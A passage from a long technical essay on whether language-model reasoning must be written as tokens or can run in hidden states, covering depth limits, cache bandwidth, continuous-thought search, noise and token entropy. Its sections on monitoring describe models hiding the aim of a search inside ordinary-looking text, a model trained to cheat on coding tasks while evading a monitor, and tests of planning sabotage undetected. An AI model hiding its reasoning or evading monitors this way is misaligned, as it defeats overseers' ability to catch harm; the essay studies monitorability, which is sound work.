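The writer then defended only a narrower claim, that the feedforward network inside a layer is wider than the layer's output, so some of what it computes never leaves the layer. This is true but probably unimportant, because these networks are only a layer or two deep and a later position can redo their work.

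A better objection is that if layer 10 first detects at one token that a text may be about politics, layer 10 has to detect it again at the next token. This is the same depth limit as in the "river bank" example, and the arguments about caching don't address it.

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, defend a careful version of starting afresh. They write generation as

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

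where $S_k$ is the text after $k$ new tokens, $M$ is the model together with its sampling, and $\oplus$ adds the new token to the end. Only the text has to persist from one round to the next, since the model can recompute the cache from it. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person who solves a problem on a whiteboard but forgets everything every ten seconds, and who can add only one word before forgetting again.

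The comparison is accurate about what information is available but misleading about how much computation is repeated. A person with ten seconds can't redo all the thinking from earlier visits, but a transformer that rebuilds its states runs all its layers at every earlier position, which makes all the intermediate results available again at the new position.

Whatever the cache's size in bits, the formula implies that the same text always produces the same cache. Suppose the model in the earlier guessing game picks a number without writing it down. Sampling is the only random step, and its result is a visible token, so the text so far fully determines the number. The cache can still hold conclusions that no reader would guess, because a reader doesn't know what the model computes from the text.

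### How much of the cache attention can use

A larger cache does not make the computation deeper, because the layer rule applies to everything in it. Information can flow along more than $10^{29}$ routes between one hidden state and another that is 31 layers higher and 100 positions later, and supporters of the second view sometimes cite such numbers. But each route has exactly 31 links, so the model gets many versions of a short computation, not a longer computation.

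The million bits also overstate what a position can take in. Each layer reads only its own keys and values, which are one thirty-second of the total, or 32,768 bits per earlier position. Each attention head then returns a weighted average of the values it reads, which is a single vector of 128 numbers, or 2,048 bits, however many positions it reads.

Averaging can also wipe out differences. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compared a sequence with a copy that repeats the last token once more. They proved that the final hidden states become more alike as the sequences grow, assuming that the signal for position fades with distance. At some length, rounding makes the two states identical, so the model can't give different answers. In Google's Gemma 7B, the states became nearly identical after about 50 repeated digits. The larger Gemini 1.5 had a similar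 problem. When asked to copy the last digit of a row of 1s ending in a 0, it started to answer 1 at around 300 digits.

Barbero and colleagues also studied how strongly each input token affects the final state, an issue known as *over-squashing*. Their bound adds up all the routes from the token to the final state, weighting each by the attention along it. An early token has many routes and the last token has only one, so early information has more chances to reach the final state. The bound treats the attention weights as fixed, although in a real model they depend on the text. Long rows of identical digits are also an unusually hard case. When the researchers put a comma after every third digit, the hidden states stayed distinct.

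Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*, tried to find out how much information models use in practice. They split an input into two parts and asked how much information the second part needs from the first. In their simplified model, the second part receives $a$ bits of summary from the first part and can look up $b$ of the first part's tokens. A problem is easy if some fixed $a$ and $b$ are enough for inputs of any length. Looking up one item in a list is easy. Deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s is hard, because the summary has to contain a count, which needs more bits as the string grows.

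GPT-4o and the Claude and Gemini models of the time mostly solved the easy problems and failed the hard ones. At length 200, none did better than guessing on the hard problems. The pattern was similar for more realistic tasks. Models could find the one negative hotel review in a collection but had trouble judging whether most reviews were positive.

A count of up to 200 fits in 8 bits, so these models failed at a task that needs only a tiny fraction of the cache's capacity. Schnabel and colleagues conclude that the usable bandwidth is a small constant, though they don't know what causes the limit. The models may have had more trouble producing an exact count than passing it on. One extra 1 changes the average of 200 digits by only 0.005, a difference that is easily lost when attention computes a weighted average.

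Writing helps here too. Schnabel and colleagues prove that with enough written steps, 2 bits of summary and 3 looked-up tokens are enough to solve any problem a computer can solve. In their tests, the reasoning model o3 did very well on the hard problems, and some runs used more than 10,000 reasoning tokens. So even a model with more layers than it needs may write things down because attention would not carry them reliably.

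All of these tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and none estimates how many cached bits a model can use on ordinary text. If attention could use only one cached bit in a thousand, each position would still pass on about 1,000 bits, about 60 times what a token can hold. The second view may well be right about how much information a later position can draw on, but that wouldn't show that a model can search for longer without writing tokens.

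### What a written trace would tell a reader

The circuit results support the claim that long serial reasoning has to use written tokens, but not the claim that people can understand those tokens. The theorems of He and colleagues hold whether or not anyone can read the chain.

Levy and colleagues illustrate the gap with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that comes up in counting problems and begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can compute each number from all the earlier ones. To get 42, it multiplies the earlier numbers in pairs, working inward from both ends of the list, and adds up the results:

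$$1 \times 14 + 1 \times 5 + 2 \times 2 + 5 \times 1 + 14 \times 1 = 42$$

The program needs the written list, but the list doesn't show this rule. The program could also write only every second number and work out the others each time. Or it could add 10 to every number, write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and subtract 10 when reading them back. The program would work just as well, but a reader would misunderstand every number.

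The purpose of a search can stay hidden in the same way. In the delivery example, the model writes the best route so far. It might write much the same thing if it were secretly looking for routes that pass a certain address. The reader would see the candidate routes but not the objective used to select them.

Korbak and colleagues accept that tokens could have private meanings, and that a chain could contain harmless reasoning while the incriminating part stays hidden. They rely on the habits that models pick up from human text. This has often worked so far, with models writing things like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task, but further training can change those habits.

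In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) measured such changes. They trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B to keep its reasoning short and had another model rate, from 0 to 4, how complete and understandable the reasoning was. The average rating on a set of hard science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48. A second round of training, which rewarded reasoning that helps predict the output, recovered 56% of this loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length.

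The effect was much larger for a smaller model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks while evading a monitor. The monitor caught only 1.4% of the cheating before the model was trained with the new method and 37.4% afterward, still with few false alarms. The model's text revealed more after training, even though the architecture, and therefore the limit on unwritten steps, had not changed.

Harmful reasoning may also be too short to need writing down, since a model that already controls something important may need only one bad decision to cause harm. Korbak and colleagues call it an open question whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning. They note that some dangerous actions will take no reasoning to carry out, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes tasks.

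How many steps a model can reason through without writing them down also depends on training. In *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?*, Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) gave models a shuffled list of links that formed five branches from a common starting point. The prompt named the end of one branch, and the model had to name that branch's first node without writing anything else. Models trained only on the answers could trace a branch back 2 or 3 steps. Other models also had to predict every intermediate node during training, through an extra output that the researchers later removed. These models could trace back 15 to 18 steps, and up to 31 in an easier version of the task with longer training.

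The number of layers still sets a limit, and ordinary training rarely supplies the correct intermediate steps. But the result means a low score on unwritten reasoning may reflect a model's training more than its architecture. Ashuach and colleagues also trained models whose written reasoning gave no sign of the unwritten computation that decided the outcome. Anyone who relies on the first view to monitor a model therefore needs to know how many steps that model can do without writing them down, and how many a harmful plan would require.

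### Findings that would separate the views

One way to test whether long reasoning must be written in tokens is to delete a model's chain of thought. He et al. did this with four open reasoning models on competition mathematics and similar problems. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points when they replaced the chain with filler. Shuffling the chain's sentences lowered accuracy by at most 4.5 points, but shuffling its individual tokens lowered it as much as deleting the chain.

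These results show that the models needed the content of the chain, but not whether the written tokens or the hidden results carried it. When the researchers changed the text, the model rebuilt its cache from the changed text, so the change removed both the original tokens and the hidden results. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent* makes the related criticism that much of the field asks models to think step by step, which changes the visible text and the amount of computation at once. It calls for experiments that vary the text, the hidden states and the number of serial steps separately.

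One such experiment would keep every written token but block or replace the cached results from the upper layers. If the model still finished its reasoning correctly, the tokens would be carrying most of the information it needs. If it failed, the second view would gain support, although a model can also fail because the intervention creates a situation that did not occur in training. Studies of planning inside models use similar interventions.

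Another experiment would paraphrase the chain and let the model continue from the paraphrase. If the answers stayed correct, the model would be relying on the ordinary meaning of the text, consistent with the first view. If they got much worse, the original wording must have carried information that a human reader would miss.

For safety, it may be most useful to measure how much writing harmful tasks require. Researchers could ask a model to plan sabotage that goes undetected, give it less and less room to write, and see when it starts to fail. They would have to repeat the test after training the model to do the steps without writing them down, since Ashuach and colleagues found that such training made a large difference. If the model still failed without writing, a monitor would at least have some text to read whenever the model succeeded. If the model succeeded without writing, a monitor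 that reads its text could miss the sabotage, even if the first view is right about long searches.

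## Two views on whether the narrow token channel is a loss

Researchers disagree about whether reducing the top hidden state to a single token does harm, even when they agree on how many sequential steps a model can compute without writing a token. Critics think the reduction discards useful information, and some want to pass the hidden state itself to the next position. Defenders think that choosing a token removes noise, and that errors would build up over long reasoning without it.

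### What sampling may throw away

Critics claim that sampling makes models repeat work, commits them to one continuation too early, and allows only what they write down to go through the layers again.

A model has to repeat work when it computes an intermediate result in too late a layer. Suppose a prompt asks for the mother of the author of *Hamlet*. The model might identify Shakespeare only in layer 60, while the weights that look up people's parents are in layers 30 to 50. The next position then has to identify Shakespeare again in an earlier layer, unless the model writes the name down. Tirosh and colleagues cite an experiment in which Biran and colleagues (2024) copied such late results back into an earlier layer. This corrected up to 66% of the failures, so the model often had the knowledge it needed but computed the intermediate result too late to use it.

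*Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning* (Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues, 2026) uses a puzzle to show how choosing too early can rule out the best answer. The task is to put a plus or minus sign before each of the numbers 2, 1 and 4 so that the total is as small as possible without falling below zero. The best total is −2 − 1 + 4 = 1. A model that writes running totals has to write 2 or −2 before it deals with the other numbers, and if it writes 2, the best total it can still reach is 5. A model could instead use a vector to hold the average of the embeddings for 2 and −2, then the average for the four totals possible after the second number, and leave the choice until the end.

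The lack of fresh layers is the same depth limit as before. In the delivery example, the model has to use three tokens to write out its route after step 4, so it reaches step 8 only in the fourth pass. If the next position could start from the hidden state in layer 8, the model would reach step 8 in the second pass. Wang and colleagues say that feedback of this kind gives unwritten results a "renewed depth budget". They also point out that it doesn't raise the overall limit of about $T \times L$ layers for $T$ tokens. Feedback helps because the model no longer has to reduce its intermediate results to a token after every $L$ layers.

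### A search that follows every path at once

The best-known theoretical support for the critics is a theorem about finding paths in a network. In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) study a transformer that reasons without sampling tokens. Like the trained system Coconut, it uses its final-layer output vector, which they call a continuous thought, as the input at the next position. The prompt lists one-way links between nodes and names a starting node and two candidates. The model has to identify which candidate is reachable from the starting node.

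Suppose the links are A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E, E→F and G→H, the start is A, and the candidates are F and H. Each node has its own embedding $u_v$, at right angles to all the others. Zhu and colleagues prove that two layers with suitable weights can make the thought after $c$ steps equal to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v$$

where $V_c$ is the set of nodes within $c$ links of the start. The thought is simply the sum of the embeddings of all those nodes, scaled to length 1.

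| Steps taken | Nodes in the thought | Weight of each node |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1 |
| 1 | A, B, C | 0.58 |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E | 0.45 |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, E, F | 0.41 |

At each step, the model finds every link that leaves a node in the current thought. The first layer copies both ends of each link into one position, and attention in the second layer then compares the thought with each link's starting node. A thought containing A, B and C matches A→B, A→C, B→D and C→E, so attention adds D and E. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so attention also adds a trace of H from the link G→H. The feedforward network removes this trace by setting every weight below a threshold to zero and making the others equal. After three steps, comparing the thought with the two candidates gives a weight of 0.41 for F and zero for H.

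A model that writes one node at a time has to try the branches in turn. It might write B and D, reach a dead end, go back to A, and then write C, E and F. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) analyzes how training produces this kind of backtracking search in models that have to write their steps.

The number of continuous thoughts needed is the graph's *diameter*, the largest distance between any two connected nodes, counted in edges along the shortest path. The best sampled-token construction Zhu and colleagues knew of, by Merrill and Sabharwal, takes on the order of $n^2$ steps for $n$ nodes. For a graph with 1,000 nodes and a diameter of 10, the continuous method takes 10 thoughts and the sampled-token method takes roughly a million tokens.

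### What the comparison leaves open

The theorem proves that a few continuous thoughts are enough, but it doesn't prove that tokens need so many more steps. A shorter method with tokens might exist, and Zhu and colleagues list proving a lower bound on the number of token steps as future work.

Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reasoning about Reasoning* that the number of written tokens must grow at least in proportion to the number of links in the graph. The proof uses the simplified model from *Lost in Transmission*, with a fixed number of summary bits and looked-up tokens. For a graph with $n$ nodes and nearly every possible link, this bound is about $n^2$, which matches the known construction. For a sparse graph, the required number could be anywhere from about $n$ to $n^2$. In their tests, GPT-5.2's token use grew about linearly with problem size, and models did much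 worse when they had too little room to write.

So tokens probably need many more steps here, but the two results allow different amounts of information per step. Tomlinson and colleagues fix the bandwidth, whereas the vectors in Zhu and colleagues' proof grow with the vocabulary. Each vector has three blocks with room for one direction per token. For the 128,000 tokens of Llama 3.1 405B, each vector would need at least 384,000 numbers, while the model's hidden states have 16,384. Directions that are only nearly at right angles would take less room, as Zhu and colleagues note, but they interfere with each other. In the sign puzzle with four numbers, Gozeten and colleagues found that small models with 32 numbers per vector could track all 16 combinations of signs and get 99% of answers right. With 16 numbers per vector, tracking all 16 combinations was no better than tracking one.

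Reachability is also unusually well suited to adding paths together, because when two paths lead to the same node, the search doesn't need to keep track of how it got there. In the sign puzzle, 20 numbers from 1 to 9 have over a million combinations of signs but at most 361 different totals, so a vector can merge most of the paths. Delivery routes are harder to merge because the next improvement to a route depends on the whole order of stops, and the average of two good routes may not be a route.

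Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, give a more general version of the critics' argument. Like Li and colleagues, they treat a problem as a circuit. A model that writes one gate's result per token needs a number of steps that grows with the circuit's size. A model that passes vectors can evaluate all the gates at the same depth together, so the number of steps grows only with the circuit's depth, provided the vectors are wide enough. They also prove that, if standard conjectures about circuits hold, models that pass vectors can solve problems that models that pass tokens can't when the chains are very short compared with the input.

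None of these proofs shows that a model will learn such a search through ordinary training. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) found signs of such a search only in models trained from scratch to reason in vectors.

Defenders can also argue that tokens don't rule out parallel exploration. A program can sample many chains and compare their answers. Gozeten and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, mixing $K$ sampled tokens into each vector is about as good as combining $K$ separate chains. A single chain can also reverse an earlier choice, as DeepSeek-R1 does in its written reasoning. Both options use extra tokens, and separate chains can't merge when they reach the same point.

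### How a token removes errors

The main argument for tokens is that they stop small errors from building up. Suppose a model keeps a running total in a vector, and each step adds an error of 0.02 in the same direction. A total that should be 17 becomes 17.02, and the next step adds its own error to that. After 26 steps, the total is off by 0.52, so the nearest whole number is wrong. If the model instead writes "17" after the first step, the next position receives the exact embedding of "17", which removes the error.

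These errors don't have to be random. A trained network only approximates the step it should perform, so its output is always slightly off. Nothing in the vector marks which part is the error, so a later layer can't easily separate it from the intended message. Long telephone lines had the same problem. An analog amplifier boosts the noise along with the voice, while a digital repeater reads each pulse as a 0 or a 1 and sends out a clean copy.

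Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, turn this into a formula. Let $c$ be the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two vectors. If each step also adds random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each of the vector's $d$ numbers, the error $E_M$ after $M$ steps satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|E_M\|^2\right] \le \frac{1 - c^{2M}}{1 - c^2}\, d\sigma^2$$

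(Zou and colleagues use an equals sign, which is correct only if every step multiplies errors by the full factor.) When $c$ is exactly 1, the fraction becomes $M$. After 100 steps, the typical error can be about 2.3 times the error of a single step if $c$ is 0.9, 10 times if $c$ is 1, and 30,000 times if $c$ is 1.1.

For tokens, Zou and colleagues prove that errors too small to change any choice of token have no effect on the final token. This follows almost directly from the definition, so the result's practical value depends on how often errors are that small. If the model gives its top token a probability of 99%, that token's score leads the next by at least 4.6, and a small error won't change the choice. At 60%, the guaranteed lead is only 0.4. Rounding therefore protects a model best when one next step is highly probable, as in arithmetic, and worst when a search could continue in several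 ways. Random sampling makes this worse, because a token with a probability of 60% is not chosen 40% of the time, even without any error.

Zou and colleagues also added noise to small GPT-2 models that were solving school math problems. The model that wrote out its steps stayed equally accurate up to a certain amount of noise, and then its accuracy fell sharply. The model that instead passed on six hidden states lost accuracy even with a little noise. The comparison isn't quite even, because the noise entered the two models at different places. The same noise did much less damage to the hidden-state model on a graph search task, where a slightly wrong vector can still lead to the right answer.

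An ordinary transformer also passes continuous vectors through its KV cache, but the layer rule lets errors build up over only $L$ layers before the result either passes through a token or goes no further. Defenders can therefore object to passing vectors in a loop without objecting to hidden states inside a forward pass.

### Whether rounding needs words

Training the network so that $c$ is below 1 would shrink every difference between vectors. Errors would fade, but so would the difference between one route and another, and the network would gradually lose the information about which route it was working on. To keep information for a long time, the network has to remove small differences and preserve large ones, as rounding does.

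However, a network can round its values without producing a token. In the proof by Zhu and colleagues, the threshold in the feedforward network sets each node's weight to either zero or the same fixed value at every step. For a graph of 1,000 nodes, the thought is in effect a list of 1,000 yes-or-no answers. This list can hold far more than 17 bits, and the rounding still corrects small errors. The noise argument therefore supports using discrete messages, but it is a weak reason to limit each message to one token.

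Zhu and colleagues chose those weights by hand, and a trained network may not learn to clean up its own vectors. Wang and colleagues trained a model that feeds its top hidden state back. When they trained it with at most one round of feedback, it became unstable over longer runs. Adding a second round in just 3% of the training batches made it stable, even over 1,000 rounds. Their model also received the sampled token at every position, and they suspect that this fixed part of the input helped. *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports that a model that reasons mostly in vectors tolerates added noise better if it writes some tokens along the way. The tokens it wrote included an unusually large share of numbers, where small errors matter most.

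### Learning from text and checking it

Defenders have other reasons to prefer tokens, and the forum post *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* gives several of them. The post uses *neuralese* to mean long reasoning in vectors that people can't read.

A model can learn to reason in text by imitating the enormous number of worked solutions people have written, but no similar collection of good intermediate vectors exists. Zou and colleagues argue that without correct examples of these vectors, models tend to learn shortcuts from the question to the answer. According to *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, earlier methods that trained continuous reasoning had to derive it from written chains, which required so much computation that they were limited to very few steps.

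Written steps are also easier to check. A wrong token is a mistake at a definite place, and the model can go back to it and try something else. Developers can read the chain to find out why a model failed or to detect misuse. One reader of the post suggested letting a model insert corrections into its own reasoning, continue from there, and train on the edited text if the answer improves. The post's author replied that models might also learn to inspect their own vectors, though this could be much harder.

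Tokens also allow parallel training, which feeding vectors back into the model would prevent. *AI 2027*, as quoted in *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures*, guesses that leading companies had not adopted neuralese because the gain was small compared with the efficiency lost by giving up parallel training. It forecasts that research will change this balance by April 2027.

Critics reply that losing parallel training matters less as training shifts toward reinforcement learning, where a model has to generate its text one token at a time anyway. *13 Arguments* notes that companies once used about 100 times as much computing power for pretraining as for later training, but the announcement of xAI's Grok 4 implied roughly equal amounts. Critics also doubt that words invented for human speech are the best code for a machine that can use vectors with thousands of numbers. Defenders can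 answer that the words may already divide the possible vectors into the groups that matter, and that a narrow channel lets the early layers specialize in basic text processing.

The post also lists a stronger claim for the critics, that neuralese is strictly more powerful in the limit. Xu and Sato found an exception in some counting problems that are too hard to solve exactly, but whose answers a program can estimate by trying random cases. A model that samples tokens can make these estimates, while one that reasons in vectors without random choices can't, assuming that some of these problems really do require randomness. The advantage comes from the randomness and has little to do with words. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* adds random noise to its vectors during training, and such noise could in principle make the same estimates possible.

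### Keeping the token and adding a vector

A model can use both the sampled token and a richer signal. Wang and colleagues combine the token with the previous top hidden state. Tirosh and colleagues combine it with the model's probabilities for its most likely next tokens, which preserves alternatives that sampling would discard. Both kinds of model still produce ordinary text and can learn from it.

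Passing a vector along with each token addresses much of the case for tokens. The token provides a clean copy of whatever the model writes, and the vector carries what the token leaves out. But errors can still build up in the vector, and training needs some way around the loss of parallelism. The text also becomes a less complete record of the model's reasoning, because a chain of unwritten steps no longer has to stop after $L$ layers. It can continue from token to token while the text looks normal.

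### Passing more text instead

Another proposal is to widen the channel with more text. The forum post *Use more text than one token to avoid neuralese* suggests turning the output vector into perhaps several tokens or a whole sentence, and encoding that text as the next input. Ten tokens could carry up to about 170 bits, and people could still read them.

*An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* suggests generating several tokens per pass during the chain of thought, then returning to one at a time for the final answer. Its author says the hard part is getting many good tokens out of one pass, and mentions a possible solution in which a small language model reads the large model's hidden states and writes the next five tokens. Each pass of the large model could then influence six tokens, or about 100 bits.

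A commenter worried that people might not understand a model that produced several unordered tokens at once, because no human text looks like that. A small model that writes the tokens in order would avoid this problem. But it would have to express the large model's result with little computation of its own, and a readable sentence carries far fewer bits than its tokens could carry. The large model would also run fewer passes for the same amount of text, and so apply fewer layers of computation per word.

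A wider channel may also be unnecessary. Another commenter argued that if 17 bits per token were a serious limit, reinforcement learning should push models toward dense language full of invented words. The chains of thought they had seen were instead full of stock phrases and repetition. This evidence against a severe bandwidth shortage is not strong, because a model that learned to write from human text may keep its habits even when a denser code would work better.

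## How much a sampled token can carry

A token can carry at most 17 bits, a limit that depends only on the size of the vocabulary. The entropy of the next-token distribution measures how uncertain the choice of token is, and in reasoning text it averages around one bit or less. A search depends more on how much the token adds to what the early layers could compute on their own, which can be a lot even when the entropy is zero.

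### The ceiling

A token sampled from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$ bits. The limit is 17.0 bits for Llama 3.1 405B, which has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and 17.2 bits for the reasoning model QwQ-32B, which has roughly 152,000. Each further bit requires a vocabulary twice as large, so doubling the 16.6 bits would require a vocabulary of 10 billion tokens.

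A message gets close to the ceiling only if it uses all tokens about equally often and the reader can decode it. Language models have difficulty using messages this dense. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) calculates that an AI agent has to store 110 to 281 bits to keep track of its task, which would fit in 7 to 17 tokens at the ceiling. But the model reading the memory needs redundancy to decode it reliably, so the actual length depends on how many tokens each item takes in that redundant form.

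The choice of words in the vocabulary can matter more than the ceiling. In *Shorthand for Thought*, Zhao, Land and colleagues (2026) added 250 frequent word sequences, such as "Let's check", to the vocabularies of three reasoning models as single tokens. This raises the ceiling for QwQ-32B by only about 0.002 bits, but after some training, the three models' reasoning was 8.1% shorter on average. Accuracy clearly fell in only one of 15 comparisons, though most of the others were too noisy to rule out a small change.

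### How uncertain the next token is

If the next token has probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, its entropy is

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

The entropy of the model's next-token probabilities is the average number of bits it takes to tell someone which token the program chose, if that person already knows those probabilities and the text so far. The entropy is 2 bits when four tokens are equally likely, and 0.08 bits when one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%.

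Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured token entropy for over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition mathematics problems. The entropy was below 0.01 for 50.64% of the tokens and above 0.672 for only 20%. They apparently used natural logarithms, which would make these limits 0.014 and 0.97 bits, so four in five tokens had an entropy below about one bit.

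The lowest-entropy tokens were mostly word endings and pieces of code or formulas, while the highest-entropy tokens were words like "wait", "however" and "suppose", where the reasoning could go in different directions. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) also found a very uneven distribution, with the lowest 60% of tokens adding almost nothing to the total.

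Averages from 2026 are similarly low. Zhao and colleagues scored 115 million tokens of reasoning by QwQ-32B. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, studied much smaller models writing their own solutions. The table converts both studies' results to bits.

| Model | Problems | Mean entropy per token | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | mathematics, code and science | about 1.2 bits | 7% |
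| R1-Distill-1.5B | school mathematics | 0.81 bits | 5% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | harder mathematics | 0.65 bits | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | school mathematics | 0.38 bits | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | school mathematics | 0.13 bits | 1% |

A thousand tokens from QwQ-32B therefore contain about 1,200 bits of new choices, compared with a ceiling of 17,200.

Some of these choices concern only the wording. Papamichalis and Ruane split the entropy into three parts: whether to write a connective or formatting token, which one to write, and which content token to write otherwise. For R1-Distill-1.5B on school mathematics, the choice of content token accounts for 62% of the total, or about 0.5 bits per token. But knowing which connective the model wrote gives 1.16 bits of information about the first content token after it.

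Reinforcement learning can lower the entropy further. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how such training improves reasoning but can, though it doesn't have to, concentrate probability on a few tokens. In one run described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps, and the agent stopped exploring.

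Entropy measures how many different ways the text could have continued, so training that lowers it while improving reasoning isn't necessarily making the token channel less useful to the model. Entropy matters for reinforcement learning because training can't shift probability between alternatives where only one token has any real chance. When Wang, Yu and colleagues trained only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, an 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as with training on all tokens, and larger models did better.

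Entropy is a poor guide to which tokens a model needs to read afterward. Papamichalis and Ruane deleted half of the tokens from R1-Distill-1.5B's reasoning and had the model answer from the rest. It solved 75.5% of the school mathematics problems with the complete reasoning, 38.7% with a random half, and 19.9% with the half with the highest entropy. Part of the difference came from copying, since the kept text often included the final answer. They repeated the test with those answers removed, keeping the tokens the model had considered least probable. Accuracy was then 41.2% with all the remaining text, 12.4% with a random half, and 8.3% with the least probable half. Scattered tokens are hard to read regardless of how they are chosen, but choosing the most informative ones by this measure didn't help.

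*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds no agreement among researchers on what entropy captures in reasoning text. Some think later reasoning may depend on low-entropy steps, which would make sense if those steps include results the model has worked out with confidence.

### Why a predictable token can still be useful

Under greedy decoding, also called temperature zero, the text so far completely determines the next token. Someone who knew the model and could do unlimited computation would learn nothing from seeing it. In Claude Shannon's information theory, the information that a token $X$ gives about anything else $Y$, once the context $C$ is known, can't exceed the token's remaining uncertainty:

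$$I(X; Y \mid C) \le H(X \mid C) = 0$$

The same is true of a thousand such tokens. By this measure, a chain of thought at temperature zero adds nothing to the prompt.

Yet deleting the chain of thought can sharply reduce accuracy. In the permutation task of He and colleagues, the prompt determines every running result, but the models' accuracy fell to chance when filler replaced those results. The researchers also described the task to Qwen3-32B in ordinary language, as an object that someone keeps turning. After four turns, the model named the final orientation correctly 62% of the time with its full reasoning and at most 3% with filler.

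The puzzle comes from assuming a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, instead measure information for a reader who can use only a certain family $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction methods. The reader's uncertainty about $Y$ after seeing $X$ is the lowest average loss that any method $f$ in the family can reach:

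$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[x](y)\right]$$

Here $f[x](y)$ is the probability that the method gives to the true value $y$ after seeing $x$. The *usable information* in $X$ is the amount by which seeing it lowers this uncertainty:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ means that the reader sees nothing. If the family contains every possible method, the result is Shannon's ordinary measure.

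An encrypted message in principle contains the same information as the original, because unlimited computation could recover one from the other. But a reader who can't break the code can use almost none of it. Decrypting the message therefore creates usable information, even though in Shannon's theory no processing of $X$ can make it more informative about $Y$.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about random number generators in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. A program can stretch a short random seed into a long string of bits. By Shannon's measure, the string contains no more information than the seed, but if the generator is secure, a reader with limited time finds nearly every bit of the string unpredictable. They suggest that the difference between a fixed-depth circuit and a chain of thought, whose depth can vary, may matter in the same way.

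A token arrives when the reader already has the context, so we need the amount that it adds. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes this conditional form, which for a token can be written as

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y \mid C) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid C) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid C, X)$$

In the permutation task, let $C$ be a long list of permutations, $X$ the running result the model has just written, and $Y$ the result after one more permutation. Let $\mathcal{V}$ contain everything that a few layers can compute. From $C$ alone, these layers can do no better than a uniform guess among 60 possible results, so the uncertainty about $Y$ is $\log_2 60 \approx 5.9$ bits. Given $X$ as well, they only need to combine it with the next permutation, and the uncertainty falls to zero. The token therefore adds 5.9 bits of usable information but no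 Shannon information.

Some everyday examples show that entropy and usable information can vary separately:

| Token | Entropy of the choice | What the early layers gain |
|---|---|---|
| "Shakespeare", once the upper layers have identified the author of *Hamlet* | almost none | the author's name |
| "ed" after "talk", where the sentence needs the past tense | almost none | almost nothing |
| "so", where "thus" was equally likely | 1 bit | almost nothing |
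| "even", where the model could equally well have started with the odd case | 1 bit | which case to work on |

Usable information also depends on which layers read the token. Higher layers at the next position can already read much of the computation that produced the token, so it may add little beyond the outcome of any random draw. Layer 1 gains the most information from the token because it can otherwise read only the embeddings of earlier tokens. By the same definition, text can in principle carry information that a model can use but a human reader does not see.

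A single token can give a reader with limited computation more than 17 bits of usable information. Suppose a prompt contains a 1,000-bit message encrypted with one of 100,000 keys, and the reader can decrypt it with a given key but can't try them all. A token that identifies the key makes all 1,000 bits usable. A reader that could try every key in parallel would gain at most 17 bits, because it could already predict the message almost as well by averaging over the keys. The 17-bit ceiling limits how many different values a token can have, but not how much a limited reader can work out from one of them. A token that names the right method for a hard problem may help in a similar way.

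Researchers could estimate the gain by training one shallow network on the context alone and another on the context plus the token, then comparing their losses. Xu and colleagues prove that such estimates become reliable with enough data if the family of methods isn't too complex. The result would still depend on how many layers the researchers allowed.

### What a search has to write

Suppose a model searches a tree with 10 levels and 4 options at each level, which gives $4^{10}$, or about a million, complete paths. Recording each choice takes 2 bits, so recording a complete path takes 20 bits. If each token carries the maximum number of bits, one path fits in two tokens.

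Other searches keep many candidates at once, known as a *frontier*. Writing out a frontier of 1,000 complete paths takes

$$1{,}000 \times 20 = 20{,}000 \text{ bits}, \qquad \frac{20{,}000}{17} \approx 1{,}200 \text{ tokens}$$

The order of the candidates usually doesn't matter, and a code that omits it would need only about 11,500 bits, or 675 tokens. But a model is unlikely to write in such a code. If it writes one token per option, it needs 10 tokens for a path and 10,000 for the frontier. That is most of the roughly 14,000 tokens per problem that QwQ-32B wrote on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, in tests by Zhao and colleagues.

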